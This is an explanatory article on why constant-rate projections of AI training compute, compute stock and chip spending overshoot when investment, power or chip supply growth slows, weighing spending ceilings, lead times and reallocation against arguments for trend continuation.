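# Overshoot in projections of AI compute growth when investment or chip supply slows

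## What is projected, and how overshoot is measured

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so many forecasts of AI start from a forecast of compute. The simplest method, a constant-rate projection, assumes that a quantity will keep growing by the same factor each year as it has recently. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and calculated that, if the trends continued, the leading system of June 2030 would hold two million AI chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, the equivalent of nine nuclear reactors. They thought the chips and the money were probably within reach, and expected power to be the main constraint.

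If growth slows before the target date, a constant-rate projection will exceed the true value. The overshoot is the ratio of the projection to the true value, so a projection of 100 against an outcome of 25 is a fourfold overshoot. Its size depends on how much growth slows and how far ahead the projection reaches. It also depends on what the forecaster projects, because "AI compute" can mean the training compute of the largest model, the world's stock of computing capacity, or yearly spending on AI chips.

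### Three meanings of AI compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, used to train one model. Forecasters usually follow frontier models, which were among the largest when they were released. OpenAI published an early estimate of the trend in 2018. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

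The compute stock is the number of operations per second that all installed AI chips could perform together. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database expresses it in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's rated peak speed for 8-bit operations by an H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. The database counts chips when they are delivered, so it includes some that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if it takes two. Total capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI.

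Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending on AI accelerators, the chips designed for training or running AI models, add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. These sums leave out servers, networks and buildings. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) uses a wider definition and reports $89.7 billion for that quarter alone, 33% more than a year earlier. Capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies, a still wider measure, has been growing by about 70% a year.

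### Units of growth

A growth factor g is also commonly expressed as a doubling time of log 2 / log g years, or as a gain of log₁₀ g orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year. When one quantity is the product of several others, their growth factors multiply and their yearly gains in orders of magnitude add. The growth factors below are Epoch AI's, and the last column is calculated from them.

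| Quantity | Growth factor | Doubling time | OOM a year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models, since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 4.3 years |
| Compute stock, since 2022 | 3.3x | 7 months | 0.52 | 5.8 years |
| Capacity of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months | 0.40 | 7.5 years |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49x | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 17 years |

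Newly sold chips add capacity to the existing stock, and these additions can grow at a different rate from the stock for years. Additions grew roughly 6x in 2023, when Epoch AI notes a surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They have grown about 2.5x a year since.

### Why the quantities grow at different rates

Growth in purchased computing capacity is growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance, the capacity that a dollar buys. In 2024 spending on accelerators grew 3.1x and price-performance 1.23x, so buyers obtained about 3.8 times as much capacity as in 2023. In 2025 spending grew only 1.6x, but price-performance rose 1.91x with the arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and capacity purchases still grew 3.1x. The annual growth multiple fell by nearly half for spending but by less than a fifth for purchased capacity, so spending alone would have overstated the slowdown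 in capacity.

For a single training run, the full chain is:

training compute = spending on the system × price-performance × training time × utilisation

Spending is in dollars, price-performance in FLOP per second per dollar, and time in seconds. Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves. Pilz and colleagues estimate that xAI's Colossus, the leading system of March 2025, cost $7 billion and could perform 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 29 billion FLOP per second per dollar. A run of 100 days at an assumed utilisation of 40% would use roughly 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4.

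The same identity works for growth rates. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the performance of leading systems grew 2.5x a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9x, which implies that price-performance improved about 1.3x a year. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. Multiplying growth in performance by growth in training time gives 3.5x a year, or 3.8x with the faster growth of company-owned systems (2.7x). Both fall short of the 5x trend in training compute. Better utilisation, a shift to less precise but faster number formats, and differences between the samples may explain some of the gap. A forecast that starts from the cost of the run instead of the cost of the system has to leave out training time, since a longer run already costs more. On that basis, Epoch AI's figures for annual growth in training costs (3.5x) and price-performance (1.49x) give compute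 growth of 5.2x, close to the 5x trend.

The supply side offers another way to decompose the same run:

training compute = chips produced × performance per chip × share used for the run × training time × utilisation

The first two terms make up the compute stock, ignoring the few chips that have gone out of service. Training compute can therefore grow faster than the stock as long as runs get longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. Taken at face value, growth of 3.3x a year in the stock and 1.4x a year in training time multiplies to 4.6x, so share and utilisation together need only have risen about 8% a year to bring the total to 5x. The rates cover different periods, and the 8% is rough.

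A company cannot outgrow the world's total AI compute indefinitely, because its share cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world stock tripled in 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI extends those rates for OpenAI and Anthropic together, starting from a combined 20% of the stock. If their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world total. A company could still somewhat enlarge its biggest training run by moving chips from other work. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

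### The overshoot formula

Suppose a quantity has the value C on the forecast date. The forecaster assumes a growth factor of a, and the actual growth factor from that date is b. After h years the projection stands at C × aʰ and the true value at C × bʰ. The starting value cancels out:

overshoot = (a/b)ʰ

If compute growth falls from 5x to 2.5x a year, a projection that still assumes 5x is twice the true value after one year, four times after two and 16 times after four. On a logarithmic scale, the error rises linearly by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. The error looks smaller when measured as a delay. Growing by a factor of M takes log M / log g years, where g is the annual growth factor, so a thousandfold increase takes about 7.5 years instead of 4.3. Every milestone takes 1.76 times as long as projected.

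Growth seldom changes on the forecast date, and it may change gradually. The overshoot is then the product of each year's ratio of projected to actual growth, a/b. If 5x growth lasts two more years before it falls to 2.5x, the overshoot after four years is 4, compared with 16 if growth had fallen immediately. One component of growth can also stop while the others continue. Epoch AI considers training runs longer than about nine months uneconomic, and the trend in training time would reach that limit around 2027. If developers did not make up the loss with more chips, growth in training compute would drop from 5x to about 3.6x, and four years later a constant-rate projection would be 3.8 times too high.

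The size of the overshoot also depends on which quantity is projected. A projection made at the end of 2024 that carried forward that year's growth in accelerator spending overshot 2025 spending by 1.9x. The same method overshot the capacity of the chips by only 1.2x.

"Growth halves" is ambiguous when growth is this fast. Starting from 5x a year, an increase of 400%, halving the percentage gives 3x, halving the growth factor gives 2.5x, and halving the logarithmic rate gives 2.2x. After four years, a projection that assumed continued 5x growth would be too high by a factor of 7.7, 16 or 25 respectively. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use the logarithmic rate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They compared OpenAI's compute trend from 2018 to 2025 with the company's spending projection, under which growth slows from about 2028. In their model, the logarithm of an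 AI system's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years late. The more distant milestone slips further because more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. The delays depend on the assumption, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable, that progress in algorithms needs compute for experiments and cannot come from labour alone, including AI labour.

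### Overshoot given a slowdown, and bias known beforehand

Whenever b is smaller than a, the formula gives a number above one. By arithmetic, then, a constant-rate projection overshoots if growth slows, in compute or anything else. Whether such projections are too high on average is an empirical question, because nobody knows b on the forecast date. If b turns out larger than a, the projection is too low. The method is biased upward only if b tends to be smaller than a across all the occasions when someone could have made a projection.

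Testing forecasts only on cases chosen for their outcomes can favour the worse forecaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. Two forecasters knew the predictable part exactly, but one of them, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96 and the other forecaster's was 0.67. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. In the same way, testing only on industries whose growth collapsed would favour anyone who always predicts collapse, and testing only on lasting booms would favour projecting a constant growth rate.

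Selecting cases by the forecast avoids the problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) advises evaluators to group forecasts by their predicted value and average the outcomes in each group. For compute, this means gathering every projection that assumed growth of around 5x, regardless of the outcome, and comparing the average actual growth with 5x. Few such projections exist, and those from the same years are hardly independent, since the same boom affected all their outcomes.

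### Logarithms and levels

Even with a complete set of cases, whether projections overshoot can depend on whether errors are measured in logarithms or in the original units. Suppose, for illustration, that a quantity is equally likely to grow 2.5x or 10x a year for the next four years, ending at 39 or 10,000 times its starting value. A projection of 5x a year gives 625, which is 16 times too high in the first case and 16 times too low in the second, so it has no bias in logarithms. But the average outcome is about 5,000, eight times the projection. If the slow case has a probability of 60%, the projection overshoots more often than not, yet it is still far below the average outcome of about 4,000.

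The mean outcome exceeds the median because compounding stretches high outcomes more than low ones. If the logarithm of the annual growth factor follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the same factor applies every year, the mean after h years is exp(½s²h²) times the median. After four years, the mean is only 13% above the median if the 90% range for annual growth is 4x to 6x, but about four times the median if the range is 2.5x to 10x.

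A trend fitted to logarithms and converted back to levels normally gives the median. Forecasting software such as the R package fable applies a correction to obtain the mean. Which one counts as unbiased depends on how the forecast is scored. Lerch and colleagues explain that forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, while forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error. A planner who has to provide electricity for the expected number of chips needs the mean, but the median is enough to judge whether a milestone is more likely than not by 2030.

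Forecasters also have to estimate the past growth rate from a short record, which complicates projections further. Jacquier, Kane and Marcus (2003), in *Geometric or Arithmetic Mean*, studied this effect for stock portfolios whose returns vary randomly around a fixed mean. They found that compounding the past geometric average, as a constant-rate projection does, gives a forecast of the level that is too low on average when the horizon is shorter than the record and too high when it is longer. When the two are equal, the errors cancel. The frontier training trend rests on about six years of data. If the logarithm of yearly growth varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, again an assumed figure, a four-year projection would be about 6% too low on average and a twelve-year projection about 70% too high. This analysis assumes that the underlying mean stays fixed, but a lasting slowdown in investment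 or chip supply would lower it.

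## The case that a constant growth rate will overshoot

Some forecasters think a slowdown in compute growth is predictable, because spending on one product cannot grow faster than the economy for long. Most of the 5x annual growth in training compute comes from spending on training runs, which has risen about 3.5x a year while the world economy has grown by a few per cent. If that spending levelled off and only the chips improved, by about 1.5x a year, a projection of 5x a year would be more than three times too high after one year and more than 120 times too high after four.

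This reasoning implies that growth will slow, but not when, and a projection that ends before the slowdown will not overshoot. Forecasters who hold this view have therefore looked for limits they can date: how much anyone can spend, how long a training run can last, how many of the world's chips one company can use, and how fast companies can build.

### How much anyone can spend

In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey calculated when the largest AI experiments would become unaffordable. OpenAI had just estimated that the compute they used was doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from six years earlier.

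Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. The price of computation had fallen tenfold every four years over the long run, but more recent data suggested a tenfold fall every twelve years. After allowing for these gains, Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The time left then depends on how far the cost can rise:

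years left = log₁₀(spending ceiling / current cost) × years per tenfold rise in cost

For a private company, Carey set the ceiling at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google. That is 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, and the trend would reach it in 3.7 to 4.6 years. For the US government, Carey used $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share the Manhattan Project took, which the trend would reach in five to six years. If specialised chips made computation another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. Carey's overall range was 3.5 to 10 years, which put the end of the trend between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2028. For the trend to continue much beyond that, economic output would have had to grow tenfold or more a year.

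In the footnotes, Carey mistakenly subtracted the price gains from 0.97, the number of years per tenfold rise in compute, instead of from its inverse, the number of tenfold rises per year. With the correction, private budgets run out after 3.5 to 4.2 years, so the conclusion barely changes. Even a large error in the ceiling would matter little, because when costs rise tenfold in little more than a year, a ceiling ten times as high is reached only that much later.

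Spending has since far exceeded the budgets that Carey used as a guide. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. The largest known data centre cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. But these sums pay for many jobs, while Carey's limit applied to a single experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, rising to between $1 billion and $10 billion for the next generation. On the 2018 trend, a single run would have cost $20 billion by early 2023 at the latest. Growth slowed when runs still cost a small fraction of that. A spending ceiling shows only the latest date at which a trend could end, and Carey did call the figures upper bounds.

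By the same formula, if a training run costs $500 million in early 2026 and the cost rises 3.5x a year, it would reach $20 billion in about three years and 1% of US GDP, now about $330 billion, in about five. A ceiling ten times as high would be reached 1.8 years later. On these assumptions, a projection that compute will grow 5x a year until 2028 stays within Carey's limits, but one that extends to 2035 needs a reason to think a single run could cost trillions of dollars.

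Carey's private ceiling also assumed that a company would pay out of its own budget. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that Anthropic instead borrowed against future payments. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion to separate companies that own the chips and buildings and collect lease payments. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The loans still depend on future revenue, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that companies may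 sharply reduce investment if that revenue does not arrive.

Faster growth also reaches any limit on compute sooner. A thousandfold increase takes ten years at 2x a year but only three at 10x. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a post revised in 2019, Ben Garfinkel objected to reading OpenAI's data as a sign that very capable systems were closer. Observers already knew how much progress AI had made. If that progress had taken more compute than they thought, each unit of compute had produced less progress, and the growth was less sustainable. Garfinkel considered this the default reading, because researchers in other fields, such as drug discovery, usually worry when inputs rise quickly. Faster growth would bring human-level ability closer if a known amount of compute were enough to reach it, but Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for such a threshold.

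If the room for growth is fixed, a higher measured growth rate in compute is a reason to expect a larger or earlier fall. But companies may be buying compute faster because they have found it more valuable, in which case they will also be willing to spend more in total. We can't tell from the growth rate alone whether a buyer is approaching a limit or has raised it.

### Longer runs and larger shares

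Two sources of growth run out even if money does not: training time and a developer's share of the world's chips. The limit on training time comes from the cost of starting too early. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer who wants the most compute per dollar by a fixed deadline T. If the run starts at time S, and H(S) is the price-performance of the chips available then,

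compute per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)

A developer who waits to start a training run can buy better chips but has less time to use them. If price-performance grows exponentially at a continuous rate of g a year, the optimal run lasts 1/g years. Sevilla and colleagues estimated g at 0.28, which gives about 3.6 years. Budgets also grow and algorithms improve while the developer waits, at rates they put at 1.03 and 0.54 a year. Adding all three rates gives 1.85 and shortens the optimal run to 6.5 months. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer can install new chips during the run. A growing budget is then less of a reason to wait, and the optimal run lengthens to 10.2 months.

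Using newer growth estimates, Emberson and Edelman (2025) put the limit on training time at 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Their central estimate is that the trend in training time reaches this limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. At the rates measured since 2020, longer runs account for about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

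However, developers do not seem to plan their runs this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 reply, compared the theory with 95 past runs and found that the chips were on average 2.5 years out of date. If developers had traded time against quality, longer runs would have used less efficient chips, but they did not. Developers also keep their chips when a run ends, so buying new ones late wastes less money than the theory assumes. Still, no run in the data lasted longer than six months, so a limit of around nine months remains plausible even if the explanation for it is wrong.

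The formula also implies that if budgets stopped growing, developers would have less reason to wait, and the best length for a training run would rise from 6.5 months to about 1.2 years. Developers could then more than double the length of their runs, a one-time gain that would offset part of the slowdown and reduce the overshoot. Until spending stalls, they could replace the lost growth in training time by using more chips, if they can get them.

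A developer can get more chips by outbidding other users, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing. In the previous section's illustration, their combined share of the world stock reaches about 80% within five years, but that assumes the stock keeps tripling each year. If new chip sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow towards that rate. With the stock growing 2.5x a year, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years if they kept quadrupling their compute. The share left for them to win from other users would shrink even faster if Google, Meta and xAI expanded their frontier work too. The leaders show little sign yet of slowing to the industry's pace. In November 2026, You found that compute spending was rising 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.

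Once these companies use most of the world's chips, their growth depends on total production. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining 4x growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even with better chips. That expenditure would be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, or almost 1% of world output. Just doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

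Growth could slow without stopping suddenly, because each year's purchases add to the stock even if spending is flat. If the two companies' growth fell from 4x to 3x a year, a projection that still assumed 4x would be about three times the actual figure after four years. Their demand might also raise production, as it has since 2023, in which case their growth would fall by less.

### How long it takes to build

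Larger projects take longer to build, which could slow growth before spending reaches any ceiling. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates a single AI lab's lead time, from planning a project to using it, at different levels of investment.

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
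| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Substantially upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time an expansion takes. Epoch AI assumes that because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, investors will prefer to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and look at the returns before paying for the next step. They have to wait longer to see those returns when each step takes longer.

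OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in September 2025, and the total was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5x a year. A constant-rate projection for 2035 would be about $40 trillion, 40 times what Epoch AI expects. This argument applies to a lab's total compute. Epoch AI thought that training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two, because labs could devote a larger share of their chips to training.

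How much lead times matter depends on whether investors wait for one stage to pay off before funding the next. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold steps, each lasting 2.9 years at 2.2x a year. If companies order the next stage before the last one has paid off, the extra year per step stretches this to 3.9 years, and the trillion-dollar cluster arrives a little under two years late. It would arrive five years late only if the delays accumulated from one stage to the next, as they would if investors waited for results each time. Anthropic's lenders did not wait for its revenue to jump in 2026 before committing much of their money, although they release it in stages as the equipment arrives.

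Companies can also shorten the lead times. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was typical, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Epoch AI acknowledged these points and said the effect might be half as large, but still expected a slowdown. Later measurements tend towards the shorter lead times in its table. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data to give a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation, and Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less. These times understate the full lead time because Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction. By then, the developer has already found a site and often arranged power.

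Such estimates can change a lot, as they did for Meta's Hyperion data centre. The 2025 article gave it as an example of a four-to-five-year lead time, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. By mid-2026, Epoch AI expected the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, almost five times as many as the largest site then in operation. However, Epoch AI considers delays to such projects more likely than early completion.

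Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, though it fitted this trend to only ten record-holding observations. It expects no site to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and expects capacity to return to the trend around the end of that year. A forecaster who looked only at the first half of 2027 could easily mistake the pause for a lasting slowdown.

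Long construction times give forecasters some warning. After reviewing the known projects, Epoch AI concluded that the largest site is unlikely to grow faster than the trend through 2028. Delays could still make it grow more slowly. For this one quantity, a projection that extends the trend to 2028 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Beyond 2028, developers still have time to start projects that nobody can see yet.

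### What growth falls back to

If spending does reach a limit, compute will still grow, but only as fast as the price-performance of chips improves. Vladimir Nesov (2025) estimated that rate in *Slowdown After 2028*. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and its planned site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the much faster Blackwell chips in 2026. The computing speed of a frontier training system would rise about 160-fold in those four years, or 3.55x a year. Nesov estimated that price-performance was improving about 1.4x a year and that the cost of a system was rising 2.35x a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026.

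At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first figure just about plausible, but thought companies probably could not pay the second unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. When spending stops rising, compute growth falls from 3.55x to 1.4x a year. At the slower rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase projected for 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years instead of six. A forecast that still assumed 3.55x growth would be six times too high two years after the slowdown and 41 times too high after four.

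Readers of the post thought that this fall was too steep. One estimated from chip supply that production would grow 1.3x a year and chip efficiency 1.2x, or about 1.55x combined. Nesov reached a similar figure by assuming that investment would grow 1.1x a year, but expected a painful contraction in the early 2030s before spending recovered. At 1.55x, the overshoot after four years is about 28x instead of 41x. Growth could also be slower than 1.4x. Another reader pointed out that chipmakers fund research from sales, so price-performance might improve more slowly if spending on chips stopped growing. Nesov accepted that this was possible but saw no clear sign in the recent record that chip progress depended on spending.

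If Nvidia's profit margin fell, the same money would buy more compute, but this would be a one-time gain. Nesov estimated that removing all avoidable margins would cut the cost of a system by at most 60% and save less than three of the 22 years. If prices fell before 2029, the extra growth would come during the boom, and the slowdown afterwards would look sharper.

In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Nesov later moved the change to 2029–2031. Nesov expected AI companies to have 5-gigawatt training systems by then, and training compute to grow little faster than price-performance afterward. The discussion of the original post had already suggested a reason for a later date. The trend implied 5-gigawatt sites in 2028, but companies seemed more likely to have 2-gigawatt sites by then and to reach 5 gigawatts in 2029–2031. If growth slows before spending reaches its limit,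 companies reach that limit later, and a constant-rate projection can start to overshoot years before they do.

Nesov's forecast also depends on how much AI companies earn. One estimate in the discussion, based on today's technology giants, was that a product of some use to everyone might bring in around $100 billion a year, enough to pay for a $200 billion project every two years. A company whose AI could do a substantial part of the world's paid work would have a market of tens of trillions of dollars. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, roughly five times its level at the end of 2025. If revenue goes well past $100 billion, companies could afford larger systems than the one Nesov priced at $140 billion, and compute growth would slow towards the rate of price-performance improvement later than 2031.

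## The case for keeping the past growth rate

Forecasters can identify limits on compute growth more easily than they can predict when those limits will bind. Carey's range of dates spanned more than six years, Nesov later pushed back the date of the expected slowdown, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University was already warning of one in 2022. Until forecasters can show that a limit is about to bind, they have to assume some growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, recommends measuring recent growth, investigating its causes and assuming that it will continue "unless there is some obvious reason to prevent this".

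The main reason to keep the past growth rate is that it has lasted so long. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010. The trend held when the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, was introduced, and Epoch AI doubts that another invention will disrupt it within five years. If the trend continued to 2030, training runs would reach 10²⁹ FLOP, about 200 times the estimate for Grok 4. This argument favours the long-run rate over the latest one, because short-term rates may not last, as with the tenfold annual growth that OpenAI measured in 2018.

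### What keeps growth going

It isn't obvious why spending on training runs should rise so steadily. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, offered some guesses to the podcaster Filan in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. A very large training run can fail and waste a lot of money, so developers scale up in steps and learn at each one which techniques still work. They also save money by waiting. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $100,000 in 2019, and five years later the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent model for about $700. If Sevilla is right, developers have been spending less on each run than they could afford. A limit on what they can afford would then not slow growth until their spending reached it, which would explain why growth continues long after someone has identified the limit.

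Competition discourages developers from halting their compute growth. If one developer's compute stays flat for a year while a rival's quadruples, the ratio between them changes fourfold. Technical leads are also short. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by only about four months in the first half of 2026. Meta, trying to catch up in 2025, promised its new research lab "industry-leading levels of compute", and Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google in April 2026. But if one large developer cut its spending and lost nothing by it, the others would have less reason to continue.

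Revenue from one generation of models helps to pay for the next. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that leading developers' revenue was growing by up to 3x a year, while the cost of training a frontier model was growing by 2.5x. At those rates, training each generation takes a smaller share of revenue than the last. But if training costs rise 3.5x a year, as Epoch AI's more recent figures suggest, and revenue still grows 3x, training's share of revenue rises by a sixth every year.

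Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone, and Epoch AI cites reports that the company would double its quarterly compute spending to $6 billion in the second quarter. Customers also seem to want more than the chips can deliver. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing 3–4x a year while demand is growing about 10x. Unmet demand helps protect the industry from a fall in one buyer's orders, since other buyers are waiting for those chips.

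When an input runs short, companies often find a substitute. Developers who run out of new text can train on images and video, or on data that other models generate. Memory makers met much of the extra demand for high-bandwidth memory in 2024 by converting capacity from ordinary memory. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, which reduces the power needed at any one site.

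Companies can also substitute outside funding for their own cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital expenditure at five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Goldman Sachs expects investors in infrastructure and real estate to supply more of the money, according to Reuters' *Private infra, real estate capital to play larger financing role* (2026). These substitutes have limits, since memory makers can convert a production line only once and companies must repay outside lenders.

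Developers can also keep training compute growing by giving the largest run a bigger share of existing chips. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity, which was growing 2.3x a year. If training compute grows 4.5x a year and runs get no longer, the share has to double roughly every year. Epoch AI had assumed in an earlier study that a single run might use 26% of AI data centre capacity, because the largest company could own a third of that capacity and devote 80% of its share to training. Going from 2.5% to 26% takes about three and a half years, so reallocation could support the trend until about 2029. With the higher growth rates that Epoch AI now reports, 5x a year for training compute and 3.3x for installed capacity, it could do so until about 2031.

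Chips also move between companies. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly pays up to $15 billion a year for this and part of Colossus 2. Frontier compute at one developer can therefore keep growing for a while even if another developer has bought more than it needs.

### Whether growth can last until 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year. At that rate, training runs would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. A run of that size would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as manufacturers had sold in total by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

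| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Minimum processing time per batch of data | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

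Latency matters because a model has to process batches of training data one after another, and larger models take longer on each batch. Beyond a certain size, adding chips cannot shorten a run enough to finish it within months. That limit was far away in 2024, and power was the closest limit.

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 GW of power. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW with their supporting equipment. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to halve the power again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power. Epoch AI also projected that US data centre capacity would grow 15% a year from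 40 GW to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. One developer could put 26% of the remaining 30 GW, or about 8 GW, into a single run.

The margin between 6 and 8 GW is narrow. If data centre capacity grew 10% a year, the low end of what Epoch AI considered achievable, it would reach only 71 GW. A single run could then draw less than 3 GW, under half of the 6 GW the trend requires. But developers could pay for new gas or solar plants, and Epoch AI thought they could expand supply quickly with three to five years' notice. It estimated that the power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030.

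In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the power needed for the largest training run of 2030 to about 10 GW. It still expected the trend to continue, partly because developers had begun to spread runs over several sites, but accepted that runs above a few gigawatts might be impossible to organise by 2030.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing analyses and also concluded that exponential growth in compute, data and algorithms is technically feasible until around 2030. They found no fundamental bottleneck in chip manufacturing or energy production at current growth rates. But they added that without continued investment, the 5x annual growth in training compute "would slow substantially". They listed as an open question whether energy production, chip manufacturing and capital expenditure can keep pace.

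For the same report, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030, and judged all four plausible. In the slow scenario, investors see lower returns while shortages of hardware and energy hold back compute. The OECD compares a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. It compares continued progress to Moore's law, which held for five decades.

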